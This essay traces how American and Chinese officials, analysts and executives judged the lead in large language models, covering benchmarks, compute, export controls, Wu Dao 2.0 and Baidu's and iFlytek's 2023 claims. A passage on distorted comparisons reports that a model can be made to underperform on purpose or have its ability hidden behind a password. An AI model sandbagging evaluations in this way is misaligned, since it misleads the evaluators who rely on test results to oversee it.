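# How China and the United States Judged Who Led in Large Language Models

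## How a lead in language models is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and the chatbots of the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek all run on such models. Companies in the United States and China build most of the notable models, and officials, intelligence agencies, analysts and chief executives in both countries have disagreed for years about who leads and by how much. Governments act on these judgments. Since 2022, American administrations have limited China's access to advanced chips, partly to keep a lead in AI whose size they could only estimate.

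Some of the disagreement arises because "ahead" can refer to time or to scores. A country can be a full year behind and only four points behind on the same day, so the figure a speaker picks affects how large the gap seems.

### Parameters, compute and chips

A neural network is a long series of calculations, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers used in them. During training, the network predicts the next word of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of models, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

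Parameter count and training compute measure what goes into a model and are uncertain guides to its capabilities. Falcon-180B, from an institute in the United Arab Emirates, has 180 billion parameters, while Llama 3-70B, which the American company Meta released seven months later, has 70 billion. Yet Llama scores 122.65 and Falcon 111.09 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. Llama was trained with about twice as much compute. But compute also misleads when enough time separates two models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scores well above it, because developers had learned to get more from each operation.

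A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the trained parameters (the "weights") so that anyone can download and run it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's website or paid interface. Epoch AI noted that by the end of 2025 nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight, while American frontier models remained closed. Open weights make a model easy to test and build on. Developers can also learn from a closed model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. When a model is built in either way, it is harder to tell whose achievement its score reflects.

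American export controls apply to the specialised chips that compute requires. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a Commerce Department rule issued that October, exporters need a licence to send China certain advanced chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the chip designer Nvidia then made versions of its restricted A100 and H100 chips for China, cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the bureau concluded that its first rule had left China able to buy chips that could train AI almost as well as the best. The bureau tightened the rule in October 2023. As described in its *Commerce Strengthens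 Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it dropped link speed as a criterion, restricted any chip above a limit on either performance or performance density (roughly, performance for the chip's size), and extended licensing to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Chinese companies could still train on chips they had bought before each rule took effect, so a model's score in 2023 or 2024 is weak evidence of whether the controls worked.

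### Benchmark scores and leaderboard ratings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The maximum is 100%, or slightly less if the answer key contains mistakes.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, based on benchmark scores or votes. A group of mostly American universities launched Chatbot Arena, which uses votes, in May 2023. A user types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains. The platform's own paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), came with a dataset of 100,000 votes. By the time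 of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the platform had collected more than three million votes.

A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into one rating per AI model. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one model's rating exceeds another's by d points, its expected score against the other is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one and a tie as half, the convention in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). For d = 100, the term 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or about 64%. The stronger model might win 50 contests in a hundred, tie 28 and lose 22. A difference of 20 points gives 53%, barely better than a coin toss, and it takes 400 points to reach 91%. A ranking hides all this. Twenty points may separate first place from fifth, and few users would notice the difference.

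Votes also record preference, which is not the same as ability. A voter who cannot check two proofs will choose the one that reads better. And if most requests are easy enough for both models, the votes will split almost evenly, even if one model is much better at hard problems.

### Stated gap, measured lag and score gap

A stated gap is a person's or organisation's claim about how far ahead or behind a country was, usually in months or years. The measured lag is the time between the two countries' first models to reach a given score. The score gap is the difference between the two countries' best scores on the same date.

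Suppose a benchmark has a maximum score of 100. Country A releases a new best model every January, and each one makes half as many errors as the last. Country B matches each score a year later.

| January of | A's best score | B's best score | Score gap | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 36 | none | – | – |
| Year 2 | 68 | 36 | 32 points | 12 months |
| Year 3 | 84 | 68 | 16 points | 12 months |
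| Year 4 | 92 | 84 | 8 points | 12 months |
| Year 5 | 96 | 92 | 4 points | 12 months |

The score gap between A and B shrinks as A nears the maximum score, which can make B appear to be catching up even though it is just as far behind in time and still makes twice as many errors as A in every row. The time lag can also grow while the score gap stays the same. If both countries gain ten points a year, a five-point gap equals a lag of six months, but if progress slows to five points a year, the same gap equals a lag of twelve months.

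The lag can be measured in more than one way. Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day and measures how long the United States has had a better one, treating scores within one index point as equal. It repeats this for every day and averages the results, which have ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. The daily lag grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops. In the invented table, this lag climbs from zero to 12 months each year and averages six. Measured from first model to first model, as in the table, the lag is always 12 months. Both figures are valid, but a stated gap of "a year" matches only the second and would seem exaggerated to a reader using Epoch AI's average.

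Estimates of the lead are also imprecise. Epoch's index puts DeepSeek-R1 at 139.33, with an uncertainty range from 136.87 to 141.20. The American frontier rose by about 0.84 points a month between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so that range spans about five months of progress. Errors that affect both countries' models alike may partly cancel when the models are compared, but the index still can't reliably distinguish a five-month Chinese lag from a seven-month one.

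Stated gaps are vaguer than either measurement because speakers rarely say which kind of gap they mean. "Two years behind" may mean that the follower is now where the leader was two years ago, or it may be a forecast that the follower will need two more years to reach the leader's present level. The two figures are the same only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. A speaker who expects chip shortages to slow China down has good reason to give a larger number for the forecast than for the current gap.

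### What distorts a comparison

Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Suppose a model would answer 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly unaided, but a fifth of the questions, with answers, were in its training text and it recalls them all. Its score rises to 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68%. In the invented table, the extra eight points can be the whole difference between the two countries. Contamination need not be deliberate, since popular benchmarks and old exam papers circulate widely online.

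The language of a test can reverse a ranking, so a Chinese leaderboard and an American one can disagree even when both are compiled honestly. Li, Jiang and Liu (2025), in *AI Development and Innovation*, tested American and Chinese models from before mid-2024 in English and Chinese. Among the 16 models tested in English, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo came first and the highest-ranked Chinese model, Baidu's Ernie-Bot 4, came fifth. Among the 14 tested in Chinese, Ernie-Bot 4 came first and GPT-4 Turbo second.

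The details of that study complicate the simple story about language. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 still ranked first and second at using Chinese, as opposed to answering exam questions in it. Ernie-Bot 4 won overall mainly because of its scores on subject exams. Li and colleagues took some of those questions from China's 2023 high-school entrance papers, whereas some of the English questions came from unpublished university tests. Chinese developers may have trained their models on more Chinese schoolwork, or on those very papers, and the scores do not show which. The overall ranking also depended on how the categories were weighted, and safety counted for 27% of the total. Meta's LLaMA 2, among the best at safety, finished above GPT-4 in English, an order that few people would take as a measure of capability. In the Chinese test, Li and colleagues replaced LLaMA 2 with a version that Baidu had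 adapted for Chinese, so that model's result cannot be credited to either country alone.

Developers' own scores deserve less trust than independent ones because the developer chooses the benchmarks, the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts and how long the model may "think" before it answers. Thinking time affects scores enough that Epoch AI keeps separate entries for OpenAI's o3 model at low, medium and high effort. A fair comparison uses scores from the same tester under the same conditions. A common mistake is to compare a company's best score for its new model with an outsider's older score for a rival. When CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, ran private tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, the model did worse than DeepSeek's technical report had suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Private questions are a good defence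 against contamination, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the result, and CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments.

Tests can also underestimate a rival's model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that a developer can make a model underperform on purpose or lock its full ability behind a password, and that researchers have no general way to set an upper bound on what a model can do. A low score therefore shows only what testers managed to draw out of the model. This worry seems small for most public releases, since companies want to look good, but it is greater if a government has reasons to hide its progress.

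### Release dates and unreleased models

Outsiders can test only the models that developers let them use. Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, a 530-billion-parameter model, in October 2021. Epoch AI lists it as unreleased and gives it no index score. Comparisons from before 2023 contain many such gaps.

Even for released models, the release date is a poor guide to when the capability first existed. After a laboratory finishes training a model, it spends weeks or months on safety tests, on cutting the cost of running the model, or on waiting for a good commercial moment. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025, almost four months later. The model must have existed in some form even before the announcement.

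The delay between finishing a model and releasing it would cancel out if laboratories in both countries waited equally long. But if American laboratories hold a finished model for six months and Chinese ones for one, a true Chinese lag of twelve months appears as 12 + 1 − 6 = 7 months between releases. Release dates plausibly understate the lag in this way, because a Chinese company that wants attention has a motive to publish quickly, while an American company with a comfortable lead has less need to hurry. The size of the error is unknown because laboratories seldom publish when they finished training.

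### Whose views count as evidence

Officials may see classified material, but they speak in defence of a policy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced the export controls of October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. In it, Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler spoke of "U.S. technological leadership" and of China's ambition to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The announcement does not estimate the distance between the two countries. Statements like hers are good evidence of how a government wanted to present the race, but not of what it had measured.

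Intelligence agencies can gather evidence that benchmarks don't provide. According to Barnett and Scher, they can intercept communications, track data centres and chip shipments, and watch for experts who suddenly stop publishing, among other methods. The public sees at most a short conclusion without the evidence behind it. Independent analysts publish their methods, so readers can find their mistakes, but they know only what companies have released.

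Company leaders know about their own unreleased models, which outsiders don't, but they have to guess at their rivals'. They also have an incentive to tell different audiences different things. An American executive who wants lighter regulation gains if Congress believes that China is close behind, but gains with investors by claiming a long lead. A Chinese founder may boast to customers while telling officials that the company is short of chips.

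Any of these speakers may say things in public that they don't privately believe. A remark that hurts the speaker's own interests, such as a founder admitting to investors that the company is behind, deserves more weight than one that serves them. Leaked internal memos and private conversations are better evidence still, though whoever leaks them has usually selected them. Spending is also evidence, but it is less precise. A government that spends heavily to slow a rival may believe the rival is close, or may believe it is far behind and want to keep it there.

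## Parameter counts and the belief in Chinese parity, 2017 to 2022

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan for AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, described its targets in June 2019 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. China's AI industry was to be "in line" with those of the most advanced countries by 2020. China was to lead the world in some fields of AI by 2025 and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Since the government aimed to catch up by 2020, it presumably believed in 2017 that China was behind.

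Many Americans drew the opposite conclusion. That November Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said China would soon overtake the United States in developing AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). He was speaking at a technology summit organised by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A month later, in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), CNAS described the plan as an announcement that China would lead the world in AI by 2025. In fact, the plan's 2025 target covered only some fields, and its target date for overall leadership was 2030. CNAS also complained that some people in the military and Silicon Valley had scoffed at the plan.

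In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Ding said that many Western observers had assumed from the plan that China was a leader in AI. Prominent people called it a Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, although the plan, unlike the satellite, was not a technical achievement.

### The argument for parity

Graham Allison, a Harvard professor of government, made a fuller case in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* (2019), for which he thanked an unnamed leader in the technology industry. He and Schmidt signed a later version together, the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, in August 2020. They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national-security uses of AI, and they compared the two countries under six headings:

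- Products. WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, and Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States.
- Finance. Of every ten dollars of venture capital invested in AI in 2018, five went to Chinese startups and four to American ones.
- Research. China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018 and was about to overtake it in highly cited papers, though not in breakthrough papers.
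- Competitions. Chinese teams took the top five places in an international face-recognition contest in 2018.
- Talent. China produced about three times as many computer science graduates a year.
- National conditions. Chinese companies faced looser privacy rules and had a president who set performance targets for AI.

Allison and Schmidt concluded that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years before China caught up and quickly passed it. They attached a condition that readers could easily miss: China's larger supply of data gave it the advantage if the next decade depended on applying known methods, but the United States had the advantage if it depended on breakthroughs like deep learning.

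Very little of this evidence concerned language models. The closest examples were a Stanford reading-comprehension contest, in which Chinese teams took three of the top five places, and some results in speech recognition. The essay's argument does not draw on GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that had appeared three months earlier. The essay's general claims also apply poorly to language models. Allison and Schmidt wrote that "brain power matters more than computing power" in AI, and they called China the Saudi Arabia of data. But payment records and photographs of faces are little help in training a program to predict text. Allison and Schmidt also said they meant to sound an alarm, which is a reason to check their choice of indicators.

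### The commission of 2021

Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Schmidt, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice-chair. Its final report came out in March 2021. The chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* conceded that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, but warned that the gap was closing quickly and that China had a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade. The commissioners credited Chinese companies with "pathfinding advances in natural language processing", the branch of AI that includes language models, without naming any. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications".

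Work explained the reasoning at a Pentagon press conference that April (Breaking Defense, *China Leads US In 3 Of 6 AI Areas*, 2021). The commission had divided AI into six layers. It judged the United States ahead in talent, hardware and algorithms, and China ahead in data, applications and integration, meaning the ability to make the other layers work together. It put the United States ahead overall because it considered the American strengths more fundamental.

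Work's only estimate of the gap in algorithms, the layer closest to language models, was that China could "catch up with us within five to 10 years". Later that month Safra Catz, Oracle's chief executive and another commissioner, said that China could overtake the United States in algorithms in as little as five years, or maybe ten, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The two commissioners gave the same range for different events, catching up and taking the lead. Neither figure came with a method, and both were forecasts, so they don't measure how far behind China was in 2021.

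Headlines made the judgment starker. Breaking Defense led with the three layers in which China was ahead, although Work had said that the United States led overall. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) used the word "dominate" in its headline, whereas the commission had written that China had the might, talent and ambition to surpass the United States in the next decade if trends continued.

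The sources of alarm were also less independent than they looked. Schmidt gave the 2017 warning, co-signed the 2020 essay, chaired the commission, and was an outside reviewer of *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021), a Harvard report published that December. He may have been right each time, but his part in all four documents means they were not separate estimates.

### Ding's case against it

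Ding disputed the premises as well as the conclusion. Allison and Schmidt, and later Work, counted central coordination among China's strengths. In the 2018 report *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding had argued that Chinese AI policy was much less centralised than foreigners thought, with ministries, local governments and companies often working against one another.

In the Asterisk interview, Ding gave a reason to expect Chinese laboratories to follow American ones. He said that researchers at Alibaba and Tencent had to meet targets for making money, whereas OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, could spend years on work with no certain return. It was easier for a Chinese company to pay for something like GPT-3 once OpenAI had shown that it worked. Allison and Schmidt had praised performance targets as a Chinese advantage, but they meant government targets for the whole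 country, while Ding meant commercial targets inside a company. Both could be right, but only the commercial targets bear directly on which laboratory tries an unproven idea first.

He also separated a country's ability to invent from its ability to spread inventions through its economy, which he called diffusion capacity. China scored very well on spending and on the rankings of top universities, but looked middling on measures such as how many businesses used cloud computing. About 400 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, against about 100 in China. These results contradicted the commission's view that China was ahead in applications. Ding answered the WeChat Pay example by arguing that mobile payments spread quickly in China because few people there had credit cards to give up and because ordinary consumers need no special skills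 to use them, advantages that industrial software and robots lack.

But the diffusion argument is weak evidence of who had the best language model. Ding said that the university count measured the talent needed to adapt a finished model to a particular job, which is far easier than training one. He based his case that Americans overestimated Chinese language models on the models themselves, especially one that appeared in June 2021.

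### Wu Dao 2.0

On June 1, 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory backed by the science ministry and the city government, presented Wu Dao 2.0 at its annual conference. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, reported BAAI's claim that the model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and 150 billion more than Google's Switch Transformer, the previous record-holder. BAAI showed it writing essays and classical Chinese poems, captioning pictures and generating images from descriptions. The academy's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said, "The way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer."

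Newspapers and technology sites treated parameter counts as a measure of ability. The South China Morning Post wrote that a model with more parameters is generally more sophisticated. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described Wu Dao as "seemingly capable of doing everything GPT-3 can do, and more". Mott, in *China Says WuDao 2.0 AI Is an Even Better Conversationalist than OpenAI*, wrote that it had claimed the "natural language processing crown", at least for now. In China, Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) presented the model's record size as a sign of the country's ambition to lead the world in AI. Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI, was less enthusiastic. VentureBeat reported that he saw Wu Dao as part of a general trend of countries training models like GPT-3 to assert their own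 abilities and represent their own cultures.

Schmidt seems to have changed his mind because of this release. According to a summary of his remarks published by the data company Scale AI, he said that "in March" Americans believed they were ahead of China, and that by June the Chinese had shown a model whose text was comparable in quality to GPT-3's. The summary doesn't name the model or the year, but the months fit the commission's report and Wu Dao 2.0. If he meant those, one announcement led him to abandon a judgment that the commission had taken two years to reach.

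Wu Dao's parameter count made it seem far more substantial than it was. Ding and Xiao (2023) explained in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* that it was a series of separate models rather than a single all-purpose model. It included the language model CPM-2, a model that matched images with text, the image generator CogView, and M6, which Alibaba and Tsinghua University built together. The largest version of CPM-2 had 198 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and another version had 11 billion.

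BAAI never properly described the system that had 1.75 trillion parameters, and Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly did so. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, the developers' own account, is unclear on this point. It introduces Wu Dao as the world's largest language model but later connects the 1.75 trillion parameters with only one of its four branches, and credits another with the largest Chinese-language model. Ding said in 2023 that Wu Dao 2.0 had never had a public interface. He and Xiao had found a BAAI "WuDao platform" that was accepting applications from users in January 2023, but they don't say whether it gave access to the largest model.

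Even a well-documented 1.75-trillion-parameter model would not have been ten times GPT-3 in any useful sense. BAAI used a mixture-of-experts design, which splits a model into many sub-networks and uses a small "gating" network to send each piece of text to a few of them. The rest stay idle, so the model does far less calculation per word than its size suggests. GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every word. Size was also a poor guide by BAAI's own account, since it claimed that CogView, with four billion parameters, had beaten OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, which Du put at 13 billion.

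A careful reader could have worked out some of this on the day. Du warned that "numbers don't tell a full story", wrote of "sub-models" and mentioned the mixture-of-experts design. He also noted that laboratories like large numbers because they attract attention, which helps with hiring and business. He found that BAAI's leaders could hardly speak for five minutes without mentioning OpenAI, which suggests that they still measured themselves against it. Ding and Xiao quote a BAAI expert who feared that OpenAI's refusal to offer GPT-3 in China might become a "technological blockade", a fear that would have made less sense if people at BAAI believed they already had something ten times better.

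### Parameters against compute

Ding and Xiao published their study in April 2023 through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. They examined 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, including both language and image models, which they chose largely for their parameter counts and training compute. They read the technical papers, interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories and followed discussion on Chinese social media. They concluded that the best Chinese models were "not far behind the state of the art" in the West.

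Their first reason was that Chinese developers had built models larger than GPT-3. Performance tends to improve predictably with scale, so size could serve as a rough proxy for ability. Their second was that some Chinese models had done well on Western benchmarks. In July 2021, for example, an English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks.

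Their own compute figures weaken the argument from size. They measured compute in petaFLOP/s-days, each of which is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The figure in the last row of the table is converted from one they gave in operations.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Compute (petaFLOP/s-days) | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
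| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3,650 | 100% |
| PLUG | Alibaba | April 2021 | 27 billion | 427 | 12% |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 207 billion | 796 | 22% |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion | 4,095 | 112% |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab | December 2021 | 260 billion | 3,634 | about 100% |
| M6-10T | Alibaba | October 2021 | 10 trillion | about 64 | 2% |

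PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3 but was trained with less than a quarter of the compute. The compute needed to train a dense model is roughly proportional to its parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes. Huawei's team trained PanGu-α on 40 billion tokens, whereas GPT-3's compute would have been enough to train it on about 183 billion. Ding and Xiao cite PanGu-α and PLUG as cases in which limited compute hurt performance. PLUG's developers planned 120 days of training but did only 35. M6-10T, a mixture-of-experts model, had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about one fifty-seventh of the compute. It has by far the most parameters of any model in the table and was trained with the least compute.

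Some of these numbers are uncertain. Ding and Xiao's table gives M6-10T the same compute as an Alibaba model a tenth of its size, so one of those entries may be wrong, but an error of several times would still leave M6-10T far below GPT-3. The discrepancy for ERNIE 3.0 Titan matters more, because their text implies about seven times as much compute as the table lists. If the table is right, ERNIE 3.0 Titan had only about 13% of GPT-3's compute, and Yuan 1.0 is the only Chinese model here that matched GPT-3's compute.

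The race for size had slowed by 2022. That year, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that more training text could matter as much as more parameters. Chinese developers still depended on American hardware. Only three of the 26 projects explicitly reported training without Nvidia chips, so most of the models that made China look like an equal were trained on the kind of equipment that the US government began to restrict in October 2022.

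The benchmark evidence is stronger but narrow. ERNIE 3.0 had only ten billion parameters when it set its English record, which is one more reason to distrust parameter counts. But developers ran most of these tests themselves, and many of the 26 models had been tested only on Chinese-language benchmarks. A high score on comprehension tasks doesn't show that a model can follow an unexpected instruction or hold a conversation.

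### "Not far behind" and two years late

Two months after the study came out, Asterisk's interviewer suggested to Ding that Chinese models were perhaps a year behind the leading American ones. Ding agreed, but then said that Chinese laboratories had produced models that performed as well as GPT-3 on various benchmarks "about one and a half to two years later". This is a measured lag, but he didn't name the models or the benchmarks, so nobody can repeat the calculation. The compute figures fit it fairly well, since Yuan 1.0 appeared 17 months after GPT-3 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan 19 months after. The study implied a shorter lag by counting Yuan 1.0 among the larger models that Chinese developers released within a year of GPT-3. According to its own table of dates, only PanGu-α was released within that year.

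The two judgments don't strictly conflict, because "not far behind" can refer to scores, while Ding's figure refers to time. But they would lead a reader to expect different things, and Ding's lag is more useful because it can be proved wrong. The study's phrase rests partly on model size, a basis that its own figures undermine.

Neither judgment shows how far China was from the frontier in 2023. Ding's estimate measures how long China took to catch up with a model from 2020. The study's sample ended in 2022, so it left out GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, a month before the study. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 59 times as much compute as training Yuan 1.0.

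Ding's more revealing remark was about InstructGPT, a method OpenAI had introduced in January 2022 to make GPT-3 more useful and less offensive. In this technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. It needs no extra parameters, so comparing model sizes doesn't reveal it. Ding thought it was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, rather than scale alone, and he had seen nothing like it in any of the 26 Chinese models. He said the idea looked simple, but making it work probably took practical knowledge that published papers don't convey.

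He acknowledged that he might have missed something, and a company could have used the method without publishing it. If he missed nothing, Chinese laboratories were at least ten months behind on this technique when the sample ended, and the lag was still growing. The last model in the sample is dated November 28, 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

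## ChatGPT and China's view of its own position, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within four months, Chinese ministers, legislators and executives were publicly discussing how far behind their country was. GPT-3 had prompted far less of this discussion. Pan (2023), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago*, recalled that China had been competitive with the United States in AI since the 2010s, and better in some areas, such as facial recognition. A year after ChatGPT's release, China was still trying to catch up.

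### A chatbot that people could try

OpenAI offered neither GPT-3 nor ChatGPT in China. GPT-3 had been mainly a tool for programmers, but anyone who got around the restriction on ChatGPT could type a question and judge the answer themselves. Several Chinese apps gave users access to ChatGPT until the apps went offline, and regulators told local technology companies not to offer the service, as The Wire China (2023) noted, citing Nikkei Asia.

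ChatGPT also wrote convincing Chinese. In February 2023 a screenshot of a fake government notice written by ChatGPT spread among residents of Hangzhou. It announced that the city would lift its number-plate restrictions on driving. According to *China's ChatGPT Fever* (Zhang, 2023), the notice fooled people because it copied the style of local officials so well. A popular joke said that Baidu's earlier chatbot, Plato, had learned to talk from the comments on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

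OpenAI had hardly tried to teach its models to follow instructions in Chinese. Jan Leike, then a researcher there, wrote that month that the InstructGPT models followed instructions in other languages although his team had trained them almost exclusively on English, and that the team still didn't know why. This weakened the argument that Chinese companies had a natural advantage at home. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, made that argument in an earnings call the same month, telling analysts that the model behind Baidu's forthcoming Ernie Bot would suit the Chinese language and market better than foreign ones.

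Some Chinese academics agreed with him. In Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, a collection of translated comments, Yi Weidong of the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called ChatGPT's answers in Chinese inadequate. Yu Guoming, a journalism professor, said Baidu had advantages in the field even by world standards, because it already made chips, software frameworks, models and applications. Ernie Bot was still unreleased, so Yu was judging Baidu by its existing technology, as others had judged Wu Dao 2.0 by its number of parameters.

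### The official response

Beijing's city government reacted first, promising in a policy paper of February 13, 2023 to help leading companies build large models "comparable to ChatGPT". It also made more than 15,000 public datasets available for training.

At a press conference on February 24, a Reuters journalist asked the science ministry about ChatGPT. Chen Jiachang, who ran its department for new technology, said that large language models had acquired some features of general AI. He also named two Chinese models that he said had met international standards. Wang Zhigang, the minister, spoke mostly about ethics and described ChatGPT as an effective combination of algorithms, data and computing power.

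Nine days later, during the annual session of the National People's Congress, Wang was more direct. Everyone who plays football dribbles and shoots, he said, but "it is not easy to be as good as Messi". In Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023), he added that anyone can make an engine but the quality differs. In his view, China had the same basic technology as OpenAI but had not made it work as well. He said that holding a conversation in real time was difficult and called it one of OpenAI's strengths. South China Morning Post's *China’s ‘two sessions’ 2023* (2023) quoted him as saying that China would have to "wait and see" whether it could get similar results. He gave no figure for the gap, but a science minister gains little by telling reporters that a foreign company does something better, so his admission deserves more weight than Chen's claim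 about international standards.

South China Morning Post's *China is playing catch-up in a ChatGPT world, Chinese lawmaker says* reported the views of Liu Qingfeng, a delegate to the congress and the founder of the speech-recognition company iFlytek. Liu said that Chinese developers had released a number of large language models but still had problems to solve in general-purpose pre-training (the first, long stage of learning from text) and in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ding had found no sign of that feedback method in Chinese papers, and Liu's remark makes it less likely that companies were using it without publishing, since he ran one of them.

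He wanted special state-level projects in which national laboratories, companies and universities would work together to close the gap with the United States quickly. He also proposed a national platform to collect and share training data. iFlytek stood to benefit from such projects, which gave him a reason to stress the gap. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, made a similar proposal to China's top political advisory body.

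In June, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui spoke at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference, where the academy had presented Wu Dao 2.0 two years earlier. He said that ChatGPT had brought the age of general AI closer and was leading a new industrial revolution. In the English version in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, he calls ChatGPT's grasp of conversation and logic "excellent", but the Chinese text uses the stronger word "highest". This is the closest the report of his speech comes to ranking the two countries. Wu described the merging of human and machine intelligence as an important future direction for AI, and did not conclude that China should simply build its own version of ChatGPT.

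### What Baidu and iFlytek claimed

Robin Li presented Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, using a scripted video instead of a live demonstration. *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) reported that investors cut about $3 billion from Baidu's value.

By June 27 Baidu was claiming that its new Ernie 3.5 model had beaten ChatGPT in "comprehensive ability scores" and GPT-4 in "several Chinese capabilities", Ye (2023) reported for Reuters. Baidu cited a test by China Science Daily, a state newspaper. According to South China Morning Post's *Baidu says latest version of Ernie Bot has surpassed ChatGPT 3.5*, the test used benchmarks including AGIEval, which is made up of exams written for people, and C-Eval, a set of Chinese multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects.

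The detailed results were less favorable to Baidu than the summary. IBTimes UK's *Baidu's Ernie Bot makes significant strides, beats ChatGPT on key tests* reported that Ernie 3.5 beat both ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the Chinese multiple-choice test. In English, it beat ChatGPT but not GPT-4. It beat neither model on a test that American universities designed and whose description fits MMLU.

On October 17 Robin Li went further and said that Ernie 4.0 was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4". Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023) describes the live demonstration he gave as evidence, in which he asked the model about buying property, set it maths problems and had it write a martial-arts novel. This was better evidence than the scripted video, but Li had chosen the questions and the demonstration did not include GPT-4's answers for comparison. By March 2024,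 Baidu's repeated claims to have matched OpenAI had drawn criticism online, according to the South China Morning Post (2024).

iFlytek followed a similar course. On May 6, 2023 Liu Qingfeng said that its new SparkDesk already beat ChatGPT at generating text, answering questions and mathematics. In Pandaily's *iFlytek Claims Its Large Language Model Outperforms ChatGPT in Three Key Areas*, he expected it to surpass ChatGPT entirely by the end of October, while the South China Morning Post reported the target as applying only to Chinese. In August a research centre of Xinhua, the state news agency, ranked SparkDesk first in a 500-question test. But Ma (2023), in *iFlytek's SparkDesk ranks first in domestic AI large language models*, makes clear that this was a ranking of Chinese models, so it can't show how any of them compared with OpenAI's.

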